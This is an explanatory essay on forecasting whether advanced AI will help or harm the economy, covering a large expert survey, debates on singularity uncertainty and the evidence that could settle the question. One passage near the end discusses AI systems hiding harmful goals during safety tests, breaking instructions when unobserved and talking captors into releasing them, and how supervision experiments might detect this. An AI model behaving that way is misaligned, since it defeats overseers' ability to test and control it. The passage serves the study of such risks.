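Market prices combine the beliefs of millions of investors into one number, while researchers running a survey can ask about each outcome separately, how sure people are, and why. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the most detailed survey of this kind on AI, led by Ezra Karger of the Chicago Fed and Otto Kuusela of the institute. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they collected answers from 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI at companies or in policy research, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. Respondents spent an average of eight hours each.

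### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews like a good PhD student, completes about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it completes almost all software jobs that would take a person five days, runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells, and drives taxis anywhere a person could. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It does years of research in months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

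The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, not how widely it is used. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the best match for the real world.

| Average probability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
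| General public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

The groups' forecasts are very close, but people within each group disagree a lot. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

Respondents then forecast about fifteen outcomes for 2030 and 2050, both unconditionally and for each scenario. For some outcomes they gave 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles. A forecaster whose 10th percentile for growth is 1% sees a one-in-ten chance that growth will be lower than 1%.

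### Which way each outcome moves

The table shows the economists' median forecasts for 2050 under slow and rapid progress. Growth is the annual average over the five years before.

| US outcome in 2050 | Recent value | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Change from slow to rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.0% | 3.5% | +1.5 points |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,600 | $91,900 | $100,000 | +9% |
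| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 points |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52.0% | 45.0% | −7.0 points |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.1% | 80.0% | +6.9 points |
| Life satisfaction (0 to 10) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | −0.2 |

(The labour share here covers the business sector outside farming, so it isn't comparable with the 60% in Korinek and colleagues' model.)

All four groups agreed on the direction of the effect for every outcome except life satisfaction. They expect faster AI progress to come with more growth and a richer median household, but fewer people in the labour force, a smaller share of output for workers and more concentrated wealth.

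Growth of 2.0% a year would take US GDP to about $39 trillion in 2050. Under the economists' forecasts for rapid progress, GDP would reach $54.7 trillion, roughly 40% more, but the median household's income would be only 9% higher. These forecasts imply that most of the extra output would not go to the typical household.

The AI experts forecast a wider gap between growth and household income than the economists do. Under rapid progress they expect growth of 5.3% a year around 2050, compared with the economists' 3.5%, but a median household income of about $95,000, which is $5,000 less than the economists expect. They also expect a labour share of only 40%. The economists divide in a similar way. Those who expected growth of at least 5% by 2030 under rapid progress had a median forecast of 46.6% for labour force participation in 2050, against 58% for the rest. So the people who expect AI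 to raise output most also tend to expect it to reduce participation most. Whether that is a harm depends on why people leave the labour force. One economist thought that AI might "make us so wealthy that people prefer leisure", while others expected workers to give up because their skills had become obsolete.

Life satisfaction is the survey's closest measure of welfare, and the groups disagree about whether faster AI progress would raise or lower it. Economists and AI experts expect it to be slightly lower under rapid progress than under slow progress. Superforecasters expect 7.0 in every scenario, and the public expects a rise from 6.6 to 6.9. The 0.2 drop that economists expect is small compared with the spread of their forecasts for rapid progress, the middle half of which run from 5.7 to 7.1.

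The Forecasting Research Institute warns that the gap between slow and rapid progress is not a clean causal effect of AI, because the two worlds would probably differ in other ways too. Suppose, for example, that progress is slow because a financial crisis has cut off funding for AI. The crisis would also lower growth by itself, and part of the 1.5-point gap would be its doing. The researchers still use the gap for a rough estimate that AI could take about 10 million people out of the labour force by 2050. (A 4.2-point fall among 270 million adults is 11 million people, which they round down.)

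The gap also covers only part of AI's effect, since even the slow scenario includes AI that can do a day's programming. Nobody forecast a 2050 without AI, so the table gives the sign of the effect of having more AI, but not of AI as a whole.

Policy could change some of these signs. The researchers asked economists what six policies would do. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected a federal job guarantee to raise participation in 2030 by 2 points, nearly the whole difference between the slow and rapid scenarios that year (61.5% against 59.3%). The median economist expected a basic income of $1,000 a month to lower participation by 2 points, which would double the fall, and gave each of these two policies less than a 1% chance of becoming law by the end of 2026.

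### Why the growth forecast stays near 2.5%

The economists' median unconditional forecast for US growth is 2.5% a year for both 2030 and 2050, barely above the 2.4% of the past five years. Eight of the nine official and private forecasts that the researchers compared it with are lower, ranging from 1.9% to 2.1%. Still, the median looks odd next to the 61% chance that the same economists gave to moderate or rapid progress. Their written reasons, as summarised by the Forecasting Research Institute, include slow adoption, shortages of power and chips, trade wars, an ageing population and falling immigration.

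Several of those reasons are about what growth would be without AI. One economist, who forecast 4% growth for 2030, expected AI to add about two percentage points and ageing, climate damage and geopolitical conflict to reduce growth. So a forecast near the trend can include a large positive effect from AI.

The economists' answers are consistent with one another. Their median growth forecasts for 2030 are 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighted by the scenario probabilities, these give

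0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

The average doesn't show how little the economists' growth forecast depends on AI. If the chance of rapid progress doubled to 28%, and the chances of the other two scenarios shrank in proportion, the average would rise only to 2.6%. If rapid progress were certain, it would rise to 3.3%. The average also leaves out extreme outcomes, because it combines medians. The median under rapid progress could be 3.3% whether the outcomes on either side of it were a mild boom and a mild slump or utopia and extinction.

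A later survey shows the same insensitivity. In February 2026, researchers put a shorter version of the questions to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, whose members answer monthly surveys about AI. The panel's economists gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, up from 10% in the main survey, and the slow scenario 25%, down from 40%. Yet the median growth forecast for 2030 was 2.5% in both surveys. The panel has different members, so the higher chance of rapid progress may reflect who answered as well as the newer models they had seen. The panel's 51 computer scientists gave a median forecast of 5.5% growth around 2050 under rapid progress, and expected labour force participation to fall to 50%.

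Both surveys had closed by early March 2026, so their probabilities don't reflect AI models released since then. If those models have improved faster than respondents expected, moderate or rapid progress is more likely than they estimated. However, the scenarios also cover robots, creative work and laboratory research, where progress may be slower than in software.

### The chance that the economy shrinks

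The researchers also measured the spread of the economists' forecasts by fitting a bell curve to each economist's three percentiles for growth and pooling the curves. The pooled distribution reflects both each economist's uncertainty and the disagreement among them. Its standard deviation (roughly the typical distance from the average) for growth in 2030 is 1.49 percentage points overall and 1.98 points under rapid progress. Four fifths of the distribution lies between 0.7% and 4.6% overall, and between 1.2% and 6.4% under rapid progress.

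The pooled curves also give the probability of outcomes that no median can show.

| Economists' pooled probability | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid progress | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth below 0% | 4.9% | 3.5% | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Growth above 10% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 5.0% |

In both years, the economists consider a shrinking economy less likely under rapid progress than overall. Rapid progress widens their distribution but also shifts it upwards, and the shift has the larger effect on the bottom end. Around 2050, they consider a shrinking economy overall eight times as likely as growth above 10%, but under rapid progress they consider the two about equally likely. The AI experts are much more hopeful about that case, giving growth above 10% a 10.4% chance and negative growth a 2.1% chance.

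None of these figures is the probability that AI lowers output, because that also depends on how the economy would have grown without AI. Still, the probabilities are not trivial, since they refer to five-year averages and US growth has not averaged less than zero over five years since the late 1940s.

The written reasons give some idea of how growth could turn negative. One economist's forecast for 2050 under rapid progress had a 10th percentile of −2%, a median of 3.5% and a 90th percentile of 7%. In the bad case, AI spreads faster than society can adapt, the gains go to a few people, the government doesn't redistribute enough of them, and consumer spending collapses. Another economist expected growth of 3.5% in 2030 and gave conventional reasons, such as the decades that factories took to switch to electricity, but wrote that for 2050 "my tails become 'weird'". This economist put the 10th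 percentile at −100% because of a risk of catastrophe of at least 10%, and might have entered the same number for the 15th or 20th percentile. The best case was "material utopia for all", entered as growth of 20% a year.

A superforecaster also entered −100%, reasoning that artificial general intelligence was more likely than not by 2050 and would bring a 40% chance of human extinction. That implies a risk of more than 20%, but the 10th percentile would be −100% whether the risk was 10% or 40%. A third respondent, an economist, wrote that humanity could lose control of AI and that most of civilisation might be destroyed, "thus reducing GDP growth to 0". The two economists described similar disasters, but one entered −100% and the other entered zero, which is not negative growth.

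The survey's headline figures leave out most of this. The institute's 80% interval for growth around 2050 under rapid progress, 1.0% to 7.0%, runs from the median of the economists' 10th percentiles to the median of their 90th percentiles. It would be the same if the economist with the weird tails had entered −1% instead of −100%. A bell curve also suits such a forecast badly, because its median always lies midway between its 10th and 90th percentiles. With percentiles of −100% and 20%, the median would be −40%, which is surely not what this economist considered the most likely outcome. The researchers also capped the pooled curves for growth at 10% so that a few outliers would not dominate the spread, although some AI experts had forecast growth well above that.

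The paper prints only a few of the written reasons, which software selected for the quality of their arguments, so we can't infer from them how many economists share these views. But at least some respondents believe the direction of AI's long-run effect is highly uncertain, even though the median forecast is a moderate 2.5%.

### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

After compiling forecasts of AI's economic effects, the economist Tom Cunningham concluded in 2025 that the "disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." On this view, Acemoglu expects small gains and the growth theorists consider explosive ones because they are imagining different AI systems. A forecaster could then settle most of the dispute by watching AI capabilities.

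The Forecasting Research Institute tested this by splitting the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the economists' forecasts into four parts. It grouped the slow and moderate scenarios and compared them with the rapid one.

| Source of the variance in growth forecasts for 2030 | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Different growth forecasts from different economists for the same scenario | 16.1% |
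| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Different probabilities of rapid progress from different economists | 0.3% |

Most of the variance comes from uncertainty that everyone shares. Disagreement about economics accounts for 16.1% of the total, and disagreement about AI for 0.3%. The total variance is 1.49², or about 2.2, so these shares correspond to typical differences of about 0.6 and less than 0.1 percentage points of growth. Economists who gave rapid progress an above-median probability had a median growth forecast of 3.3% for that scenario, compared with 3.5% for the rest. The researchers therefore concluded, contrary to Cunningham, that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy.

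The conclusion is right about these economists, but the ratio of 16.1 to 0.3 exaggerates it. Disagreement about AI affects this calculation only if the scenarios lead to different growth. The middle half of economists put the chance of rapid progress between about 7% and 20%. If rapid progress adds one point to growth, that 13-point difference in probability changes the growth forecast by 0.13 points. If it added 28 points, as some technologists expect, the same difference would change the forecast by about 3.6 points. The paper gives a similar example with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth from it, and the other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%. In that example, which scenario happens accounts for 89% of the variance.

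Grouping the slow and moderate scenarios also leaves out the economists' largest disagreement about AI, which is how likely slow progress is. An economist who gives the slow scenario a 60% chance instead of 17%, and lowers the moderate scenario's chance by the same amount, should expect about 0.26 points less growth, since the two scenarios' median growth forecasts are 0.6 points apart. Within either scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts spans 0.7 or 0.8 points. By this comparison, disagreement about economics matters about three times as much as disagreement about AI, not fifty times.

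Respondents who accept the rapid scenario may also imagine different things, because its description sets only a minimum. One may picture AI that barely meets it by 2035, and another AI that is far beyond it. The researchers acknowledge this problem but think it is small, because respondents who departed from the description mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics.

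Cunningham's claim is more plausible for the gap between economists and the most bullish technologists. No group in the survey forecast close to 30% growth, even under rapid progress, though the researchers acknowledge that their sample and scenarios may not capture the most extreme beliefs about AI. But disagreement about the economy also contributes to that gap, since AI experts forecast 5.3% growth for 2050 and economists 3.5% when given the same description of rapid progress. Evidence of faster AI progress should therefore narrow the dispute between technologists and economists somewhat, but it will do little to settle disagreements among economists.

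### Reasons to discount the answers

The Forecasting Research Institute invited 4,866 experts, but 147 (3%) finished the survey, and it excluded 26 of them for not meeting its criteria. Only two of the 69 economists were on its list of famous economists, such as Nobel laureates. Those who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers gave more weight to experienced economists and those in North America. This lowered the economists' forecast of growth in 2050 under rapid progress from 4.0% to 3.5%, and their forecast of labour force participation from 58% to 55%. The drop in the labour force forecast is about 3 points, compared with a 4.2-point gap between the slow and rapid scenarios.

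The researchers also suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past values because the survey's web page prominently displayed historical data beside each question. Someone looking at a chart showing decades of growth between 0% and 5% might hesitate to type 15%. This would make forecasts too cautious in both directions.

Other features of the survey may have discouraged unusual views about the sign. The researchers emailed experts and invited them to reconsider if their forecasts implied a direction for AI's effect that contradicted more than 85% of respondents, if that direction differed between 2030 and 2050, or if their median growth forecast was below −2% or above 30% a year. These checks can catch typing errors, and nobody had to change an answer. The institute removed only self-contradictory forecasts, in which the unconditional forecast lay outside the range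 of the three conditional ones. The whole process had little effect on the overall results. For example, it lowered the economists' growth forecast for 2030 under rapid progress from 3.5% to 3.3%.

Still, forecasting an effect that changes sign over time isn't a mistake. One superforecaster kept such a forecast after review, expecting AI to raise growth up to 2030 but thinking that by 2050 the harm from data centres' energy and water use and from mass layoffs could outweigh the productivity gains.

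The survey also had a multiple-choice question about AI's effect on growth by 2050. Respondents could choose a limited effect, an effect like that of electricity or the personal computer, or a larger boost than from any earlier technology. There was no option for lower growth.

The superforecasters built their record of accuracy mostly on geopolitical questions that were resolved within about a year. Nobody has a record of forecasting the economy 25 years ahead during a technological revolution, so the superforecasters may not be the best guides here. The institute awarded its prizes for the best written reasons rather than for accuracy, which it could hardly have scored in time.

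### What AI researchers and economists say about good and bad outcomes

In 2025, the Clark Center in Chicago asked its US panel of economists whether AI would substantially raise growth or unemployment over the next decade. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's review of earlier surveys, most panellists were uncertain about the size of the effect but agreed that AI would raise productivity. This matches the models, in which AI raises output as long as people stay in control, but a forecaster cannot infer from it whether people will be better off.

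Katja Grace, Harlan Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Respondents estimated the probability that the overall long-run effect of AI that outperforms people would fall into each of five categories, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). About 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents, still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

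Most respondents expect a good outcome, but many of them are not very confident. A researcher who gives 60% to good outcomes, 30% to bad ones and 10% to extinction counts as an optimist, but may still expect AI to be bad on average if extinction is bad enough compared with the good outcomes. Between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction, depending on how Grace and colleagues worded the question. The economists' 4.4% for a shrinking economy in 2050 under rapid progress is hard to compare with that, because the AI researchers were considering the whole future and the economists only five years of GDP.

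AI researchers are not necessarily good judges of these probabilities. They know how the systems work, but that knowledge is little help in predicting how governments, firms and voters will respond. Their answers also change a great deal with the wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined forecast reached 50% in 2047. When they asked the same about every occupation, it reached 50% in 2116. An occupation consists of tasks, so the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year gap is much larger than most differences between groups of experts, so the exact probabilities in any single survey deserve little weight.

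## Whether the direction of a singularity can be judged in advance

Some writers regard the probabilities in such surveys as guesswork, because they think nobody can know whether machines more intelligent than people would make the world better or worse. They mostly accept that ordinary AI raises output, but they doubt that anyone can predict the size or even the sign of a singularity's effect.

### The case that nobody can tell

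Forecasting a direction requires a model of how the economy works, a record of similar events, or a list of the relevant considerations and a way to weigh them. Sceptics argue that all of these fail at a singularity, and that part of the outcome depends on choices nobody has made yet.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) described the singularity as a point "where our models must be discarded". Animals adapt to problems only as fast as natural selection lets them. People can try out ideas in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. Vinge expected machines that try out ideas even faster to change the world as much as people have. If he was right, people can predict how a singularity will affect them about as well as chimpanzees could have predicted how farming and cities would affect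 chimpanzees.

The speed of advanced AI is a smaller obstacle to forecasting than the ways its thinking might differ from ours. Vinge doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight, and he thought a greater intelligence might differ from ours just as deeply. He also expected minds that could copy themselves, merge and change size. Asking whether people are better off assumes that the same separate people exist before and after, and in such a world they might not. Even a milder technological revolution can change how people judge whether they are better off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, pointed out that such revolutions reshape culture and perhaps human nature. People in 2060 who had grown up without jobs might be content with a life that most people in 2026 would dread.

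History offers no case of people building something more intelligent than themselves, and forecasters who extend long trends have a mixed record at best. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes one forecast that was too high and one that was too low. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 the physicist Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth normally levels off, fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and predicted a ceiling of about 72%. The US figure is now around 92%. Forecasting whether a singularity's effect will be positive or negative is harder still, because there are no past data to fit a curve to.

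Fisher and Severini conclude that people disagree about whether AI will transform society mainly because they view history differently, and only partly because they disagree about the technology. They set aside the question of whether the transformation would be good or bad, which is unlikely to be easier to answer than whether it will happen.

*Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) defines a crucial consideration as one that would overturn a conclusion rather than only adjust it. For example, a hiker who has spent hours refining a course by compass may notice that the needle has come loose, which makes all that work worthless.

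Arguments about powerful technologies can flip several times in this way. Bostrom's example is whether a government should fund nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the atomic scale. It promises better medicine and clean energy, so the government should fund it. But terrorists could make weapons with it, so the government shouldn't. But less responsible people will develop it anyway, so the government should. But the responsible countries are already ahead, and extra money would only leave them less time to prepare for the dangers, so the government shouldn't. But nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, so the government should. Bostrom continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think the sequence ended where he stopped.

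A forecast of whether a singularity would be good or bad becomes less reliable the more crucial considerations remain undiscovered. Suppose a forecaster has concluded that it would be good, and each undiscovered consideration has a 30% chance of reversing that verdict. With n of them left, the chance that the current verdict matches the final one is (1 + 0.4ⁿ)/2, which is 70% for one, 58% for two and 53% for three. A long, careful argument for either verdict could therefore be little more reliable than a coin toss, unless the forecaster had reason to think that few considerations remained.

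The remaining premise is that the sign depends on future choices, so nobody can find it by studying AI today. In *The Macroeconomics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Erik Brynjolfsson and Gabriel Unger describe a good and a bad future for productivity growth, the labour market and industrial concentration. They call the bad future "the path of least resistance" in each case, and think that reaching the good one will take deliberate policy. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue in *Power and Progress* (2023) that technology has no built-in direction. Companies choose whether to develop machines that replace workers or make them more useful, and powerful people influence who receives the gains. In medieval Europe, for example, lords and the church took most of the gains from better ploughs and mills. AI companies also choose how long to test a system before releasing it.

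### Signs that survive the argument

Each of these premises is partly right, but together they prove less than they seem to. Vinge himself forecast that progress would accelerate, that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs, and that competition would defeat any attempt at a ban. He also thought that people could still make a singularity less dangerous by setting its initial conditions, though he admitted that the right nudge might be hard to identify. Choosing those conditions would require some idea of which ones lead to better results.

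Some economic relationships will still hold even with much more intelligent AI. Workers' total pay will still equal output times the labour share. Machines will still need energy, land and materials, so the owners of those things will still be able to charge for them. The models that predict AI will raise output assume that humans stay in control. A singularity could easily end that control, but it gives little reason to doubt the prediction if people do stay in charge. A forecaster can therefore be fairly sure that AI will raise output if it stays under control, but quite unsure whether its overall effect will be positive or negative, because that depends on how likely control is.

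Extreme growth makes output hard to define. Suppose an economy produces 50 units of manufactured goods and 50 units of personal care, each at a price of 1. A singularity multiplies the goods by 1,000, while half the carers use their gains to retire, so care falls to 25 units. At the old prices, output has risen from 100 to 50,025. But goods are now 10,000 times cheaper relative to care, so at the new prices, with care still at 1, output has fallen from about 50 to 30. US statisticians take the square root of the product of the two growth ratios, about 500 and 0.6, which gives a 17-fold rise. Official output would therefore rise, but partly because of a statistical convention, and a family looking for a carer might be worse off.

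Crucial considerations are much more likely to reverse some forecasts than others. Bostrom said that the sign of economic growth was "very difficult to tell", but he was asking whether faster growth improves humanity's prospects over billions of years. He did not doubt that growth makes people richer. He also said that reversals should be rarer for ordinary goals, because billions of people have tried to live well and learned from the results, and because hardly anyone values a billion years of life a million times more than a century. Median household income in 2035 is an ordinary outcome in this sense, so a 30% chance that each new consideration reverses the forecast is probably too high. Neither reason applies to a forecast of whether a singularity will be good for humanity in the long run.

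An outcome can be predictable even if it depends on choices. Forecasters often estimate the chances of laws and elections, and the economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey estimated the chance of a basic income. Brynjolfsson and Unger's remark about the path of least resistance is a forecast of what will happen if nobody makes an effort.

### Cowen, Alexander and the safe uncertainty fallacy

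In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what to conclude from uncertainty about AI's effects. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, a post on Marginal Revolution, Cowen recommended "radical agnosticism". He wrote that nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead and nobody can foresee where AI will lead, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction. He added that destruction is much easier to describe than a working future society, so people who argue about the future for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He concluded that society should "take the plunge" with AI.

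Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict anything about a situation, it will be fine. If astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody could say what it would do, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander then suggested a better argument that Cowen might have meant, which is that people have made about a hundred major inventions and none has wiped out humanity, so the risk from the next one is close to zero. He answered that more intelligent species have succeeded less intelligent ones about a dozen times in human evolution, and the older species disappeared every time, which suggests a risk close to 100%. His circle calls this kind of argument "reference class tennis", because each side can always return the other's comparison with a new one.

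A forecaster can still combine the two comparisons into one probability by weighting them. A standard rule for small samples adds one success and one failure to the record. This gives a risk of about 1% for 0 disasters in 100 inventions, and about 93% for 12 replacements in 12 successions. Someone who considers the inventions nine times as relevant as the species gets 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 93%, or about 10%. That may give the species too much weight, since some of them evolved into their successors and Neanderthals left DNA in people alive today. At 99 to 1 the risk is about 2%. The weights are a judgement, but a forecaster can give a probability this way without an agreed reference class. A small doubt about the relevance of the inventions has a large effect on the result.

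The probability of extinction doesn't depend on how finely someone divides the alternatives, though Cowen can also be read as arguing that extinction must be improbable because it is only one of many possible futures. By that reasoning, Astral Codex Ten points out, anyone could reduce the danger from an approaching alien starship by thinking of more reasons for a friendly visit.

Alexander's quotations omit the best part of Cowen's case. In Marginal Revolution, Cowen argued that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, with American power under strain and war in Ukraine, so society can't choose to stay as it is. This is a good argument about the counterfactual. If the chance of a catastrophe this century were 15% without AI and 12% with it, AI would make people safer even though it might itself cause the catastrophe. If the figures were 15% and 25%, it would make them less safe. But someone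 who is radically uncertain has no grounds for thinking the first pair of figures more likely than the second. Cowen also wrote that the good from AI would considerably outweigh the bad, a confident forecast of the sign that his agnosticism can't support.

Alexander's own rule is that anyone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%, but the result depends on how the possibilities are divided. The rule gives 50% if the question is whether AI will cause extinction, while the same reasoning gives extinction a third if the possible answers are riches, little change and extinction. Philosophers call this the problem of multiple partitions. Alexander put the risk of extinction at 33%, but he said he reached that number by thinking about the question at length, so it doesn't depend on the rule.

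Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, argued that people who expect AI to destroy humanity need to make a more convincing case. Richard Ngo, who then worked on OpenAI's governance team, had already conceded in a comment that Marginal Revolution (2023) published that researchers had written too few formal papers, though he doubted that a formal model would help much. Cowen's demand is fair, but people who expect AI to be good on balance also need to make a convincing case.

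Not knowing whether AI's economic effect will be positive or negative doesn't by itself justify either reassurance or alarm. To argue from this uncertainty that AI companies should carry on, or that they should stop, someone needs a further claim, either about how bad the bad outcomes are or about what would happen without AI. Uncertainty about the sign also doesn't make a catastrophe likely. Someone who gives a 50% chance that AI will lower wages may think that, if it does, wages will almost certainly end up only a few percent lower.

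### Fifty percent, a range or no answer

A forecaster who finds the sign uncertain could say 50%, give a range, or decline to answer. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) draws a distinction that helps with this choice. In simple cluelessness, every reason to expect harm from an act is matched by an equal reason to expect the same harm from not acting. For example, helping an old woman across the road delays other people by a few seconds. That can change which children they conceive, and a descendant of one of those children might be a murderous dictator. But walking past her might produce a dictator in the same way. A reasonable person gives the two possibilities equal weight, so they cancel, and the benefit to the old woman decides whether to help.

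Complex cluelessness arises when there are serious reasons on both sides of a question, the reasons differ in kind, and there is no agreed way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that hands out bednets against malaria. Saving a child's life is good for the child, but it probably also affects population size, and there are reasonable arguments both that the world has too many people and that it has too few. These arguments are not symmetrical, so they do not automatically cancel out.

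The effect of a singularity is a clear case of complex cluelessness. The reasons to expect a gain, such as cheaper production and faster discovery, have no exact counterparts among the reasons to expect a loss, such as concentrated ownership or AI that escapes control. So 50% is not a neutral answer. Greaves notes that no plausible principle requires equal probabilities whenever the arguments for and against something are inconclusive. A forecaster who says 50% has to defend it like any other number. (Yim, in *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, rejects the distinction and considers cluelessness a worse problem than Greaves does. If so, the simple cases become harder, and the singularity gets no easier.)

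Greaves explores the idea that people in complex cases should hold a set of probabilities rather than a single one, keeping every value that the evidence doesn't rule out in favour of another. The table applies this idea to three outcomes in 2050, assuming a singularity has happened. The input ranges are invented, and wide enough that many optimists and pessimists could find their own views in them. For simplicity, the table assumes that nobody gains if control fails.

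| Outcome, compared with no AI | Chance that control holds | Chance of a gain if it does | Overall chance of a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average income | 60–95% | 95–99% | 57–94% |
| Median household income | 60–95% | 50–90% | 30–86% |
| Average pay from work | 60–95% | 10–60% | 6–57% |

The range for average income is wide but lies entirely above 50%, so a forecaster with these inputs can say that a gain is more likely than not. The range for median household income extends both above and below 50%, so the sign is unknown. Most of the range for pay is below 50%. Using a single figure of 50% for all three would hide these differences.

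Greaves leaves open that a single precise probability may be right. People who choose a job or decide whether to have children face the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most reach a judgement without agonising over it. A forecaster can give both a best estimate and a range around it. A range of 0–100% amounts to declining to answer, which is right when the question has no settled meaning, such as whether merged and copied minds would be better off than the people they came from. That reason for declining doesn't apply to whether the median household in 2050 can buy more than it could have without AI.

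### What evidence would settle the sign

The ranges will narrow only when people learn more about the inputs. The most important inputs are whether very capable AI stays under control, how far machines can replace human labour, who owns the gains, and how fast AI improves itself.

Evidence about whether people will keep control of advanced AI matters for forecasting every outcome, because losing control could make all of them negative. This evidence is hard to get because a system with harmful goals would benefit from behaving well during tests. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance that people will keep control. A lab runs a demanding test that a safe system passes 90% of the time and a dangerous one passes 60% of the time, because it can hide its goals. A pass raises the estimate only to 78%, while a failure lowers it to 37%. If researchers could read a system's goals from its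 internal workings, so that a dangerous one passed only 10% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate to 95%. Forecasters will therefore learn little about the sign from good test results until tests can detect hidden goals.

A forecaster would learn more from trends across generations of models than from any single test. If each more capable model broke its instructions less often when it had no sign that anyone was watching, a gain in average income would become more likely. If it broke them more often, a loss would become more likely, even during a boom. Vinge argued that confinement could never work, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than its captors would eventually persuade them to release it. Researchers can test a small version of this claim by having weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones and measuring how often the stronger ones break rules undetected as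 the gap in capability grows.

Whether wages rise or fall depends mainly on how far machines can replace labour. Under partial automation the average wage should eventually rise, but that forecast would reverse if a general robot could do unfamiliar jobs in ordinary buildings without help, for less than a person earns. A robot that costs $60,000 and works 6,000 hours a year for four years costs $2.50 an hour, or perhaps $5 with power and repairs. An electrician on $30 an hour would then keep that wage only for work that customers refuse to give to a robot. If people kept control of AI, the same robot would raise output while lowering wages. If robots kept failing at such jobs while employers bid up the pay of people who can do them, a wage gain would become more likely.

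Ownership matters most for the income of the typical household. Suppose a household gets 90 from work and 10 from shares, pensions and benefits, and AI halves its pay. Its other income has to rise from 10 to 55 for it to break even. If it starts with 70 from work and 30 from other sources, the rise needed is from 30 to 65, a little more than double. A law that gave households a claim on AI profits before their pay fell would therefore make a gain more likely. Such a law is possible, since Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue since 1982. Households could also gain without owning anything if several companies sold equally good AI and competition kept its price low. If one or two companies could keep raising their prices without losing customers, a loss would be more likely.

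How fast AI improves itself affects the sign of its economic effect mainly by determining how much time people have to respond. Researchers can estimate this speed by measuring how much more efficient AI software becomes, with computing power held constant, each time the total research effort to date doubles. If efficiency more than doubles, and AI does the research, each round of improvement takes less time than the one before. If it less than doubles, progress slows unless companies keep adding chips. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate that research productivity across the economy halves about every 13 years. AI could double research effort much more often than that, so this decline alone doesn't rule out acceleration.

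A finding of rapid self-improvement would make a large gain in output more likely if people keep control of AI, but it would make keeping control less likely, because researchers would have less time to notice and fix problems. It would worsen the outlook for wages over the following decade, because builders could not supply capital, and workers could not change occupations, as fast as AI improved. Other evidence would also go out of date faster. If AI went from slightly better than people to far better within a year, a safety test from the start of that year would apply to a system that hardly anyone still used by the end of it.

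## Writing a forecast that covers both directions

After estimating how likely people are to keep control of AI and how far machines can replace workers, a forecaster still has to turn those estimates into a forecast that others can check. Most published forecasts reduce to a single number, which can hide the possibility of a large gain, a large loss or both.

### From a question to a distribution

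A forecast needs a question that specifies an outcome, a date and a counterfactual, such as "How much higher or lower will US income per person be in 2050, after inflation, than if AI had stopped improving in 2026?" Nobody could check an answer to a question as vague as "How will AI affect the economy?" The forecast also needs an estimate of income in the counterfactual. If income grew by 1.5% a year without further AI progress, it would be 43% higher in 2050 than in 2026. An AI effect of −90% would then leave income per person at about a seventh of its 2026 level.

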